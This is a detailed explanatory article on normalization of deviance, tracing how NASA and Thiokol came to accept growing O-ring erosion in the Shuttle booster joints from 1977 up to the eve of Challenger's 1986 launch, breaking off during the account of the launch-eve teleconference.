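# Normalization of deviance and the gradual drift of unwritten standards in organizations

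## What the term means, and how the Shuttle was approved for flight

Normalization of deviance is the process by which a group comes to see departures from an expected standard as normal and acceptable. It usually develops in small steps. Something unexpected happens, no harm follows, and the next occurrence seems ordinary, even if it is slightly worse. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan named the process in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a study of the United States space agency, NASA, published in 1996 and expanded in 2015. The term is now also used outside spaceflight. US Navy leaders, for example, used it to help explain two ship accidents in 2017 that killed 17 sailors.

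Most discussions of the idea draw on two accidents. The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, also killing seven, because a piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident in 1986 and later worked as a researcher and writer on the staff of the official board that investigated the Columbia accident.

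### Rules and working standards

"Deviance" here is a sociological term for a departure from what a group expects, and it need not imply wrongdoing. In *System Effects*, a later chapter on both accidents, Vaughan writes of experts "repeatedly normalizing technical anomalies that deviated from expected performance." An anomaly is an observed result that the design or specification did not predict, so in her usage the hardware was the first thing to deviate.

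A looser definition circulates more widely. The security writer Bruce Schneier quotes it, attributed to Vaughan, in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* (2016), a post about a Gulfstream jet that crashed on takeoff in 2014 after its pilots had repeatedly ignored checklists and warnings. Under this definition, people grow so used to deviant behavior that they stop seeing it as deviant, even though they far exceed their own safety rules. This fits the Gulfstream pilots well enough, but it makes rule-breaking part of the definition, and a group can drift a long way without breaking any rule. It also makes normalization of deviance sound like a bad habit. Vaughan rejected that reading of Challenger in Retro Report's documentary *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*: "This was not individuals getting used to something. This was organizationally supported."

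A formal rule is a written requirement, specification or procedure. A working standard is the level of damage, risk or departure from the rules that people accept in practice, whether or not anyone has written it down. For example, a sign on a fire door in an office corridor tells staff to keep it shut. One morning someone wedges the door open for ten minutes during a delivery and stands beside it, and nothing goes wrong. A few months later the door is left open during every delivery, then on hot afternoons, then all day. The sign has not changed, but staff have gone from never accepting an open door to accepting it most of the time. They made each decision about a few minutes or a single afternoon, without ever deciding that the building could do without a fire door. Drift is this kind of gradual change, made through many small steps whose total nobody chose.

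The term does not cover every case of the same door being left open. An employee who wedges it open for a cigarette break, and removes the wedge when the safety officer comes round, knowingly breaks a rule. Hiding the wedge is a sign that the old standard still has force. Someone who forgets once to shut the door has had a lapse, which doesn't change the standard as long as everyone else keeps shutting it. The company might also ask a fire engineer whether the door could stay open, fit a magnet that releases it when the alarm sounds, and take down the sign. This changes the standard as much as drift did, but somebody examined the whole change, approved it and can answer for it.

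In practice, deliberate violations can also become normal once everybody commits them. Experience sometimes gives people good reason to relax a standard, as when a part turns out to be tougher than its designers thought. To the people involved, a sound adjustment may look exactly like the first step of a drift. If anything distinguishes the two, it is whether somebody compares the present standard with the original one and asks if the total change is justified.

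### The joint in the booster

At launch, the Shuttle's orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew, rode on a large external fuel tank with a solid rocket booster on either side. Workers at the launch site in Florida stacked four segments to make each booster's motor, and engineers called the connections between segments field joints. According to the June 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the lower rim of each segment (the tang) fit into a channel in the top of the segment below (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, each 0.280 inches thick, ran around the joint and closed the gap between tang and clevis. The primary ring was the one nearer the burning fuel, and the secondary ring was there to seal the joint if the primary failed to.

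Thiokol, the contractor, had based the design on the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built. The Titan joint had a single O-ring that could take the full combustion pressure but normally didn't have to, because the insulation of neighboring segments fitted tightly together in front of it. Thiokol's joint had only a layer of putty in front of its two rings, so they did have to take that pressure. The second ring seemed a clear improvement because it provided a backup, and a port between the rings allowed a leak check without pressurizing the whole motor. NASA's selection officials praised this arrangement in 1973 as an innovation that increased reliability.

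The putty had two jobs. It lined the joint on the side toward the fuel and kept the heat of combustion off the rubber. It also helped to set the seal. As pressure rose at ignition, the gas was supposed to push the putty outward like a piston, the putty would compress the air trapped ahead of the primary ring, and the compressed air would force the ring into the gap. This had to happen very early, because the same rising pressure bent the metal and opened the gap wider. A ring that moved too late could let gas blow past it. (Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* presents the putty as something engineers added later to solve the O-ring problem. The Presidential Commission's account has it in the joint from the start.)

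The joint was designed to keep hot gas from reaching the rubber O-rings. The Presidential Commission found that neither Thiokol nor NASA expected the gas to touch the rings, much less burn part of them away. Because the original expectation was no contact at all, even a slightly scorched ring was an anomaly, and anyone who wanted to call some amount of scorching tolerable had to work out that amount afterward.

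A leak was dangerous because the gas could cut through steel. In its list of critical parts, NASA described the result of a failed joint as eroded metal, a burn-through, a probable burst of the case, and the loss of the vehicle and crew. The external tank, full of liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, was beside the booster. On Challenger's last flight, the leaking gas struck the tank and led to its breakup.

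Engineers had no readings from the rings during flight and could examine them only after crews recovered the boosters from the sea. NASA recovered the boosters on nearly every flight because it planned to use each motor case up to 20 times. Engineers therefore got evidence about the rings between launches, in time for the meetings to approve the next one.

### Who had to say yes

Thiokol, later Morton Thiokol, won the contract for the booster motors in November 1973, largely because its costs were the lowest. The contract was worth an estimated $800 million. The company designed, built and tested the motors, and inspected the recovered parts. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, which had never managed a solid rocket motor program, supervised the work. Marshall's engineers reviewed Thiokol's analyses and sometimes disputed them. The Johnson Space Center in Houston ran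 the Shuttle program as a whole, and NASA headquarters in Washington gave the final approval.

These organizations met in a fixed order before every launch, starting with the companies that had made the hardware and working upward. NASA called this procedure the Flight Readiness Review.

| Level | Who was responsible | What happened there |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Contractors, including Morton Thiokol | Each certified in writing that its own hardware was ready to fly |
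| III | Project managers at Marshall and Johnson; the center director at Kennedy, the launch site | The project managers received the contractors' certificates, and Kennedy verified its launch support equipment |
| II | The Shuttle program manager at Johnson | Every part of the program confirmed that it had finished manufacture, assembly, testing and checkout |
| I | The Associate Administrator for Space Flight, at headquarters | A final conference, about two weeks before launch, brought together NASA's senior managers and the contractors |

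Marshall added its own step at Level III, a presentation to the center's director. After the Level I conference, a Mission Management Team took over, and it met again 24 hours before liftoff. This "L-1" meeting covered unfinished work, new or continuing anomalies and the weather forecast. Senior officials encouraged people to report any concern that came up in the last two weeks, so in principle a problem could still stop the launch late in the process. The Presidential Commission described the whole procedure as carefully planned, but complained that in Challenger's case, what the lower levels knew about the seals had not properly reached the upper levels.

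### Critical parts, constraints and waivers

NASA also graded the hardware. Engineers identified how each part could fail and classified it by the worst possible result. A part was Criticality 1 if its failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew and it had no backup. If a part had a backup but its failure could have the same result, it was Criticality 1R, with the R standing for redundancy. The lower classes, 2 and 2R, covered failures that would cause only the loss of the mission.

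These grades described the consequences of a part's failure but not its likelihood. The National Research Council, which audited the system after the accident, objected that NASA's instructions treated all parts in the top two classes alike, although some were far more likely to fail than others. The top grade was also fairly common. Vaughan (2004) reports in *Theorizing disaster* that more than 700 of the Shuttle's approximately 60,000 parts were in the same category as the boosters.

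Under a 1977 program requirement, most of the Shuttle's systems had to be at least "fail-safe," meaning that they could suffer one failure and still bring the mission to a successful end. A Criticality 1 part did not meet this requirement, so to fly with one NASA needed a waiver, a signed and recorded exception to a formal requirement, and a written argument for keeping the part as it was. In December 1982 Marshall moved the booster joint from Criticality 1R to Criticality 1 after accepting test results showing that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had bent under pressure. Headquarters approved the waiver for the joint on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch.

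Waivers were routine. The National Research Council counted an average of two per launch for the launch commit criteria, the separate conditions for letting a countdown go ahead, and it questioned a practice that "institutionalizes" exceptions. It also found that NASA had few consistent criteria for granting a waiver on a critical part, and that the written arguments leaned toward proving the design safe. A signed waiver therefore showed that a responsible person had made a decision, but it was much weaker evidence that approval had been hard to get.

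"Acceptable risk" was another official label, for a known remaining hazard that NASA judged tolerable for flight. NASA explained in a 1981 document that the Shuttle was experimental, that some hazards would remain after every precaution, and that engineers had to decide before each launch whether they could accept them. The phrase therefore appeared in risk assessments for parts all over the vehicle.

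The last of these devices, the launch constraint, dealt with problems that had already appeared. Under a 1980 Marshall instruction, any open problem in one of the four critical classes counted as a constraint until engineers had resolved it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. NASA's rules also required Marshall to report the constraint to Level II. In practice, Vaughan explains, a constraint forced an extra review before each launch, and a manager who was satisfied with the result could waive it for that flight, so it did not necessarily keep the Shuttle on the ground.

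Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, had this power over the seals. When William Rogers, chairman of the Presidential Commission, asked him what a constraint meant, Mulloy replied that his team had to present data on whether the latest observation was "within our experience base," and whether the earlier analysis that found the situation acceptable was still valid. Each review therefore compared new damage with old damage. Every flight that came back with a scorched ring enlarged the experience base, so by 1985 it could include damage that would have been well outside it in 1981.

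## 1977 to 1985: how the accepted damage to the booster seals grew

Engineers had evidence of a problem with the booster joint in 1977, four years before the first Shuttle flew. From then until January 1986, Thiokol and NASA kept finding behavior that the design did not allow for and reasoning that it was acceptable. The table gives the main steps, with erosion depths from the flight-by-flight record published by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Erosion is hot gas eating into an O-ring, and blow-by is hot gas passing a ring before it seals. An O-ring in a field joint was 0.280 inches thick. The nozzle joint, which connected the motor case to the exhaust nozzle, had a primary and a secondary ring like the field joints. NASA's labels for its later flights, such as 41-B, are not in launch order.

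| Date | Observation | Limit then in force | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1977, ground test | Pressure opened the joint by up to 0.052 inches | The joint should close under pressure | Keep the design and add shims |
| November 1981, STS-2 | 0.053 inches of erosion in a field joint | No erosion | Keep flying, without discussing the erosion at the next flight's reviews |
| February 1984, 41-B | 0.040 inches in a field joint, 0.039 in a nozzle joint | No erosion | Accept up to 0.090 inches |
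| August 1984, 41-D | 0.028 inches in a field joint, 0.046 in a nozzle joint, with blow-by | 0.090 inches | Call the erosion "allowable" |
| January 1985, 51-C | 0.038 inches in a field joint, blow-by in four joints, heat on a secondary ring | 0.090 inches | Accept the risk |
| April 1985, 51-B | 0.171 inches on a nozzle joint's primary ring, 0.032 on its secondary | Predicted maximum of 0.070 and 0.004 inches | Impose a launch constraint, then waive it flight by flight |
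| October 1985, 61-A | 0.075 inches in a nozzle joint, blow-by in two field joints | Past experience | Report it as "within previously accepted experience" |

The deepest field-joint erosion found before Challenger's last flight was also the first, on STS-2, so an engineer who compared each new field joint with earlier ones would have seen no new record. But damage became more frequent and took new forms, while the official figure for tolerable erosion rose from zero. Nearly every acceptance is documented under someone's name. By the end of 1985, the standing position was that a joint meant to keep gas off its O-rings could let gas past the first of them, though nobody is on record as deciding this all at once.

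### A joint that opened when it should have closed

In September 1977 engineers filled a motor case with water and raised the pressure to about one and a half times that of a burning motor. The pressure bent the tang and the inner side of the clevis away from each other, although the engineers had expected it to bend them toward each other and squeeze the rings tighter. They called this *joint rotation*. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of the Marshall center, explains that the joint was thicker and stiffer than the case walls on either side, so the walls pried it open when they bulged outward under pressure.

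Thiokol and Marshall interpreted the test differently. Thiokol had put the same rings through 20 cycles of pressure and release, and they had leaked only in the last few. Its engineers concluded that the repeated cycles had ruined the rubber and that a joint that survived so many cycles was sound. They proposed careful assembly and shims, small metal clips that would hold the joint tight. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, thought the gap itself was the problem. He wrote in October 1977 that making no change was "unacceptable" and that the best long-term fix was to redesign the tang.

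Ray then drafted two memos that his superior, John Miller, signed and sent to more senior managers. The first, in January 1978, warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure." The second, a year later, reported that the secondary ring could completely separate from its sealing surface. The Presidential Commission found no reply to either. In February 1979 Ray took the measurements to two O-ring manufacturers. One said the gap was larger than any it had seen, and the other was surprised that the seal had performed so well.

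By 1980 Thiokol had fired seven complete motors on the ground without a leak, and Marshall's managers gave those firings more weight than the pressure tests. They also deferred to Thiokol because Marshall's own specialists had mostly worked on liquid-fueled rockets. However, the firings tested the joint under easier conditions than those of a launch, because engineers had crawled through the hollow center of the test motors after assembly and packed extra putty into any gaps. Ben Powers, one of the Marshall engineers who wanted a redesign, recalled that after repeated refusals his group accepted that it had lost and tried to do the best it could with the existing joint.

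In 1980 a NASA committee reviewing the whole Shuttle asked for motor firings at temperatures between 40 and 90°F, and for a burst test with one of the joint's two rings removed. The program answered that existing and planned tests covered the matter. That November the joint went onto the critical items list as 1R, the category for parts with a backup. According to the same entry, nobody could verify the backup once pressure passed about 40 percent of the expected maximum. When the Commission showed this wording to Arnold Aldrich, the Shuttle program manager in 1986, he said he would have rated the joint 1 instead of 1R. The written requirement for redundancy had not changed since 1977, but NASA was now willing to certify redundancy it could not demonstrate.

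### Erosion on the second flight, and a stricter category

After STS-2, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary ring in the right booster to a depth of 0.053 inches, nearly a fifth of its thickness. Marshall's project office traced the damage to a hole in the putty about as wide as a pencil, and blamed heat and humidity for making the putty tacky during assembly. It expected refrigeration to fix the problem. According to *The Challenger Accident*, the office notified headquarters of the anomaly but did not enter it in Marshall's problem-tracking system.

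The Presidential Commission found no discussion of the erosion at any level of the reviews for STS-3. Those reviews covered other anomalies and noted that some were not Criticality 1 or 2 failures. The claim that NASA formally accepted every step is weakest here, because people certified STS-3 in writing without addressing the erosion on the previous flight, which the design did not allow.

High-pressure tests in May 1982 confirmed what Ray had written about the secondary ring more than three years earlier. The results led NASA to reclassify the joint as Criticality 1 that December, which meant it officially had a single seal, and to waive the fail-safe requirement the following March.

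Most of the people involved still believed that the joint had two working seals. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the justification for keeping the joint, argued that one ring was enough, citing the Titan's record and the ground firings. He also cited a measurement suggesting that the second ring would stay in place anyway. Judson Lovingood, a senior manager at Marshall, told the Commission that the backup would be missing only if the parts had the worst possible combination of dimensions and the primary ring failed after about the first 170 milliseconds. Glynn Lunney, who managed the Shuttle program at Johnson and helped approve the waiver, assumed redundancy "most of the time." Neither the critical items list nor the waiver contained this qualification. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver for headquarters, remembered thinking that the booster was one of the least worrying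 parts of the program.

Two officials told Commission investigators that NASA approved the waiver so that STS-6 could fly the following week, but Weeks denied any connection. Mulloy, the booster project manager, told headquarters on 17 March, 11 days before Weeks signed the waiver, that the change was not an open item. The formal rule became stricter while the working standard hardly moved, which is the opposite of how drift is usually described. The effect was similar, though, because managers could cite a completed waiver while relying on a backup that the waiver treated as unreliable.

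Official accounts differ on the joint's subsequent category. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA later demoted it to 1R. The Presidential Commission found that it stayed at 1 from 1982 onward, although most problem reports from Thiokol and Marshall continued to list it as 1R. Contractors at Marshall were still entering 1R on 7 March 1986, more than five weeks after the accident. Wiley Bunn, who headed reliability and quality assurance at Marshall, told investigators that his side "kept sticking" the wrong label on the reports and called it a plain quality failure. The Commission's version seems better supported, since it had both the list entry and Bunn's admission. A demotion would have required another formal decision, so staff more likely just kept using the old label.

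### From no erosion to 0.090 inches

On 41-B, in February 1984, gas eroded primary rings in one field joint and one nozzle joint. Thiokol filed a problem report and presented the damage at a review on 2 March. Nobody had mentioned the STS-2 erosion in a Flight Readiness Review until then, more than two years after it occurred. Keith Coates, an engineer at Marshall, had just complained that Thiokol had no data to support its confidence in a damaged ring and that its plan for solving the problem was very weak. Data soon arrived, and on 8 March, at the next level of review, presenters described the erosion as "acceptable" for the first time.

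Their argument rested on two numbers. Thiokol had calculated how deeply a jet of gas coming through a hole in the putty could cut into a ring. The gas would rush in only until it had filled the space in front of the ring, so the cutting had to stop somewhere, and the calculation put the maximum at 0.090 inches. Thiokol had also tested a ring with simulated erosion of 0.095 inches. It still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi), about three times the pressure in the motor. The margin between the worst predicted damage and the damage in the test was therefore

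(0.095 − 0.090) / 0.090 ≈ 5.6 percent.

Mulloy later offered the Commission a much wider margin. He said tests had shown that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, and the worst erosion in a field joint had been 0.053 inches, which made "a factor of two and a half." Alton Keel, the Commission's executive director, pointed out that the 1984 reviews had relied on a calculated maximum erosion of 0.090 inches and a tolerance of 0.095, and Mulloy agreed that this left about 5 percent. Mulloy's wider margin is reassuring only if the next flight cannot do more damage than the worst so far. The narrower one allows for worse damage than had yet occurred, but it depends entirely on the calculated maximum being right.

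George Morefield, chief engineer of the contractor United Space Boosters, wrote to Mulloy in dissent the day after the 8 March review. He noted that the Titan had flown over a thousand pressure joints with no failure, and said he thought the Shuttle's joint was more likely to fail. He wanted a panel to study the putty. At the end of the month, Mulloy took Thiokol's argument to headquarters and recommended flying 41-C "accepting possibility of some O-ring gas impingement." Headquarters agreed.

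This was a new standard, which *The Challenger Accident* describes as a dilution of the original. Marshall recorded it openly in the March entry of its problem report, which gave the two numbers, predicted more erosion on future flights and concluded that the problem was "not a constraint to future launches." The change took about five weeks from the launch of 41-B, and NASA's most senior Shuttle officials attended the meeting that approved it. Mulloy said afterward that everyone recognized the erosion as something "we couldn't be proud of," but that nobody had proposed stopping flights until they could eliminate it.

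Hans Mark, NASA's deputy administrator, ordered a formal review of how crews sealed the joints. The order carried the note "Outside the Flight Readiness Review," so mission 41-C could launch before the review was complete. Thiokol sent a plan in May 1984 and its final response in August 1985, by which time the Shuttle had flown nine more times.

On flight 41-D in August 1984, a little soot got behind a primary ring in a nozzle joint, the first blow-by in either kind of joint. At the September reviews, Mulloy spoke of "allowable" erosion and reported that the maximum possible erosion was less than the allowable amount. A calculation and a laboratory result that had served six months earlier to justify a single flight were now being used much like a specification, although the design requirement still allowed no erosion.

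### How the leak check added to the damage

Before each flight, ground crews checked the rings by pumping nitrogen into the space between them, at first to a pressure of 50 psi. In 1983 NASA had to switch putties because the manufacturer had stopped making the original, and engineers found that the putty alone could hold back 50 psi, so a faulty ring might pass the test. They raised the pressure to 100 psi and then to 200 psi, starting with the field joints on flight 41-B and extending this to the nozzle joints during 1985.

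At 200 psi the nitrogen used in the leak check broke through the putty, so if the joint held pressure, the ring had to be sealing. But the nitrogen left holes in the putty, typically about an inch wide. At ignition each hole could direct a jet of burning gas at one part of the primary ring. The check also pushed that ring to the wrong side of its groove, so it had to move back across before it could seal.

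The Presidential Commission reported nozzle-joint trouble on 12 percent of flights when the leak-test pressure was 50 psi, 56 percent at 100 psi and 88 percent at 200 psi. It counted one field-joint anomaly in the first nine flights and said that more than half of later missions had field-joint trouble. Its own flight table shows such trouble on only six of the 15 flights from 41-B to 61-C, which is still a large increase.

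Leak-check pressure may not have been the only cause. The Commission also listed the new putty and a new way of laying it, the end of O-ring inspections at the launch site, more reuse of the motor cases, and a new contractor for assembling the boosters. Still, the nozzle figures rose with each increase in pressure, and Thiokol's small-scale tests produced no ring damage when engineers left the putty out. Before a test firing in May 1985, staff photographed the leak check blowing bubbles in the putty.

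Thiokol and Marshall knew about the connection. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineering manager, had written in April 1984 that the higher pressure might increase the chance of erosion, and when a Commission member asked Mulloy whether this had concerned him, he answered, "Yes, sir." They kept the 200-psi check because they were more worried about flying with an undetected bad ring. That trade was defensible on its own terms, but it also meant that the March 1984 standard allowed much more damage than its wording suggested, because the 0.090-inch figure limited only the depth of erosion and NASA had never limited how often it could happen.

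### Cold rings

Flight 51-C launched on 24 January 1985 after three very cold nights on the launch pad. Its O-rings were at 53°F, the lowest temperature of any flight until then. In one field joint, soot had passed the primary ring along 110 degrees of its circumference, and heat had reached the secondary ring without eroding it. Roger Boisjoly, an O-ring specialist at Thiokol, said the grease between the rings had blackened "just like coal."

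The erosion on 51-C was 0.038 inches deep, well under the 0.090-inch limit and less than on STS-2. Boisjoly was more worried about the blow-by. On most earlier flights, the ring had sealed before a jet of gas cut into it. Gas blowing past an unsealed ring burns away the rubber much faster, and the joint closes only if the ring seats before it loses too much material. The limit had been worked out for a ring that had already sealed, so 51-C could meet it and still be a more dangerous result than any before it.

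Mulloy sent Thiokol an urgent request for a full history of the erosion, and on 8 February Thiokol presented its most detailed analysis yet. It told Marshall that low temperature had "enhanced probability of blow-by" and that the next flight might behave the same way. It also described the cold spell as the worst temperature change in Florida's history, and concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable." Although NASA had officially stopped counting on a backup seal two years earlier, Thiokol based this conclusion partly on the secondary ring working. Its engineers took the heat damage to that ring as evidence that it functioned as a backup.

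The analysis ran to 18 pages for one of Marshall's reviews on 12 February, but the version headquarters received on 21 February was one page long and did not mention temperature. That version justified the risk by "limited exposure and redundancy" and cited the review for 41-C. NASA thus used a decision about gas jets striking sealed rings to support flying after hot gas had passed unsealed ones.

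Mulloy doubted that temperature mattered, because rings had suffered damage on warm flights too. Thiokol had a plausible mechanism but had not demonstrated a correlation, and neither side did the statistical work that might have settled the question. Thiokol did run a bench test in which engineers squeezed a ring between two metal plates, moved the plates apart at roughly the speed at which the joint opened, and timed how long the rubber took to regain contact. At 100°F the rubber never lost contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

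The seals in the joint had to work in a fraction of a second. When Russell sent these results to Marshall on 9 August 1985, he estimated that the secondary ring would seal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, was less likely to seal between 170 and 330 milliseconds, and had only a slight chance of sealing between 330 and 600. A ring that took 2.4 seconds to spring back at an ordinary Florida temperature was far too slow to follow the metal by itself. The plates did not reproduce the gas pressure that helped push a ring into place in a real motor, so the test could not show that a joint would leak at 50°F, but it gave good reason to find out whether one would. Russell also wrote that Thiokol had no reason to suspect the primary ring would fail once it was past the ignition phase. Neither organization added an O-ring temperature limit to the launch rules.

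### A primary ring that never sealed

Thiokol took apart the left nozzle joint from 51-B on 25 June 1985, almost two months after the flight. Gas had eroded the primary ring, which had apparently never sealed, to a depth of 0.171 inches, then reached the secondary ring and eroded it by 0.032 inches. In February, Thiokol had predicted maximum depths in a nozzle joint of 0.070 inches for the primary ring and 0.004 inches for the secondary, so the actual erosion was about 2.4 times the predicted maximum in the first ring and eight times in the second. The Presidential Commission calculated that the same error in a field joint, which had no dependable backup seal, would mean 0.225 inches of erosion, or four-fifths of the ring's thickness.

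Marshall and Thiokol reasoned that because crews had checked the nozzle joint at only 100 psi, the putty could have hidden a ring that was faulty from the start. Engineers could keep their predicted maximum because it applied to rings that sealed, and this one had not. They proposed checking nozzle joints at 200 psi in the future. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why the failed analysis of the nozzle joint had not made him suspicious of the analysis of the field joint. He replied that crews already checked field joints at 200 psi, and that this guaranteed the ring could seal.

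The explanation may well have been correct about that one ring, but it relied on a procedure that blew holes in the putty. Crews had already used 200 psi on four nozzle joints, and all four had eroded. Jesse Moore, the head of Shuttle flights at headquarters, did not know this and left the review on 2 July believing that the higher pressure would reduce or eliminate the erosion. Marshall had presented the problem to him as "closed," with a new argument for accepting erosion of a secondary ring, and had not mentioned that 0.171 was far above the predicted 0.070.

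Mulloy eventually rejected this reasoning. In a later interview quoted in *The Challenger Accident*, he said that if engineers had made one fatal error of judgment, it was accepting flights with a destroyed primary ring and a damaged secondary one.

Mulloy considered the damage serious enough at the time to impose a launch constraint. It took effect in July 1985 and covered every flight from 51-F onward, but applied only to the nozzle joint. He later told Ride that he had not really thought about why the field joint had no such constraint, and suggested that erosion of a secondary ring had seemed new, while erosion of a primary ring no longer did. Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row, from 51-F to 61-C. Marshall did not report the constraint to the Shuttle program office at Johnson, and the Commission found no mention of it in the briefing papers for any review. Thiokol's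 witnesses said they had not known of it either, although the company's letters cited the number of the problem report that contained it. Investigators and scholars later disagreed about whether the waivers broke NASA's rules.

### Boisjoly's memo and the August briefing

On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, in a letter reproduced in full in the Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials* on the accident. He described the company's "mistakenly accepted position" as flying "without fear of failure" while it studied ways to reduce the erosion. He argued that the damage to 51-B had drastically changed that position. If a primary ring failed to seal in a field joint, he warned, whether the joint held would be "a jump ball" because the secondary ring could not keep up with the opening gap. The result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order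 - loss of human life."

Unusually, he questioned the accepted position as a whole, while reviewers had considered only whether the latest damage fit within it. In the memo he asked Thiokol for a full-time team with real authority, because the unofficial one formed 12 days earlier was "essentially nonexistent," but he did not ask the company to stop flights. On 22 August his colleague Arnold Thompson, who supervised structural design, called the seal problem "acute" and recommended thicker shims and slightly larger rings, 0.292 inches across. In the case he had calculated, these would nearly double the squeeze on the rubber. Thompson told the Commission that the larger ring would not fit properly in some factory-assembled joints, and that some people feared inspectors would confuse two rings of nearly the same size.

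Between these two memos, on 19 August, Thiokol and Marshall presented the full erosion history to NASA headquarters. They reported that 5 of 111 primary rings in field joints had eroded, and 12 of 47 in nozzle joints. They named the field joint as the highest concern and called its lack of a good secondary seal "most critical." They concluded that it was safe to keep flying as long as crews checked every joint at 200 psi, kept the seals clean and met the requirements for squeezing the rings.

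At this briefing, headquarters officials were shown nearly all of the accumulated change together, though not the temperature results, which complicates the idea that nobody ever saw it. The Commission thought the information they received was enough to require a fix before the next flight. The officials were considering a repair plan alongside a finding that flights could continue. They do not seem to have asked whether NASA would have approved such a joint in 1981 if it had known what it knew by the time of the briefing.

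Thiokol announced an official task force the next day and soon had 43 possible designs for the field joint and 20 for the nozzle joint. Marshall had already ordered 72 steel case segments with an extra metal lip to keep the joint from opening, but the long-term changes were more than two years away. The task force had five full-time engineers in a company division of about 2,500 people. In October Robert Ebeling, one of its managers, began a report with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. By December he was telling fellow members that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. He later told the Commission that he had voiced this concern, but "unfortunately, not to the right people."

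### The problem leaves the books

Reviews in the autumn of 1985 covered the rings in a line or two. After 61-A, which had 0.075 inches of erosion in a nozzle joint and blow-by in two field joints, Mulloy reported to headquarters that the nozzle erosion was "within previously accepted experience." It exceeded the 0.070-inch maximum that Thiokol had predicted in February, but it was well below the erosion on 51-B, which now counted as accepted experience. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the experience base to "an elastic waistband."

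On the next flight, 61-B, both nozzle joints eroded and gas got past one of the primary rings. Participants in the headquarters review on 11 December were told that there had been "No 61-B flight anomalies." Mulloy explained later that since NASA had accepted erosion and expected it, "it was no longer considered an anomaly to be resolved before the next flight." His reasoning fit the definition of an anomaly, because everyone was predicting erosion by then, so Marshall could drop the damage from the list without any improvement in the joint.

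In December 1985 Marshall's director of engineering wanted to clear problem reports that had been open for more than six months, including one on the O-rings. Engineers normally closed a problem after correcting it and checking the correction. Russell nevertheless drew up 17 reasons for closing this one, including the existence of the task force, and Thiokol sent the request to Marshall on 10 December. When Rogers, the Commission's chairman, asked Russell why he would close a problem he was still trying to solve, Russell said he had been asked to do it.

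Staff at Marshall noted on 18 December that they had received the contractor's closure, and on 23 January 1986 that "the problem is considered closed." Mulloy and Lawrence Wear, who managed the motor project under him, testified that both entries were mistakes. They said they had turned down the request and meant to keep reviewing the seals before every flight. According to Mulloy, the error kept the constraint from coming up in the reviews for Challenger's last mission, because the tracking system showed no open problem. The last of those reviews took place on 15 January, eight days before the final entry, so his explanation can be right only if the December entry was enough to keep the constraint from coming up.

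Mulloy and Wear maintained that the constraint still applied to that mission and that Mulloy had waived it as before. The Commission found six waivers for the earlier flights but none for this one. Challenger launched five days after the final entry. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers had argued in a teleconference against flying in the cold.

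## January to June 1986: the launch decision and the first explanation

NASA called off Challenger's launch at 12:36 p.m. on 27 January 1986 because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected the temperature to fall into the low twenties Fahrenheit overnight. At about 1 p.m., Wear, who managed the motor project at Marshall, raised the first question about the O-rings when he asked a Thiokol manager whether the company was worried about the cold, given what it had said after 51-C. At a 2 p.m. meeting, managers discussed what the cold might do to the launch pad's drains, eyewash stations and fire-suppression water, but nobody mentioned the O-rings.

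When the question reached Utah, Ebeling called a meeting with Boisjoly and other engineers. He recalled that within an hour they were adamant that the launch would be far colder than any earlier flight, and colder than the conditions for which Thiokol had qualified the motor. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, obtained a forecast of 26°F for launch time. He asked his colleagues in Utah to prepare charts and recommend a minimum temperature. He wanted this to be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision."

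In a first call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. Lovingood, at Marshall, took this as a recommendation to delay and proposed alerting Aldrich, the Shuttle program manager. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, thought Thiokol was only raising questions, and he decided not to take the matter higher. They arranged a second call for that evening, with more experts and the charts.

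### The teleconference

The second call began at about 8:45 p.m., with some of the charts still handwritten. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident listed 34 participants: 14 at Thiokol's plant in Utah, 15 at Marshall and five at Kennedy. Boisjoly explained that cold would make the rubber harder and the grease around it thicker, so the primary ring would take longer to seal. He compared a cold ring to a brick pushed into a crack where a sponge should go. He feared that the ring would not seal within the first 170 milliseconds, after which the secondary ring was a poor backup.

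Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. He knew only that the launch would be "away from goodness in the current data base." Someone else pointed out that flight 61-A had also had blow-by, at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that he had inspected the hardware from both flights, and that 51-C, at 53°F, had far more soot behind its rings, and the soot was blacker. Lund, the vice president for engineering, then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

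Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programs, for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend launching against his engineers' advice. Mulloy then argued that NASA had justified flying on a single seal since 1982 and that Thiokol's data did not change this justification. Marshall also had two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, though in a laboratory fixture, not an actual joint. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation ("somewhat appalled," in his testimony), but that he would not launch over the contractor's objection.

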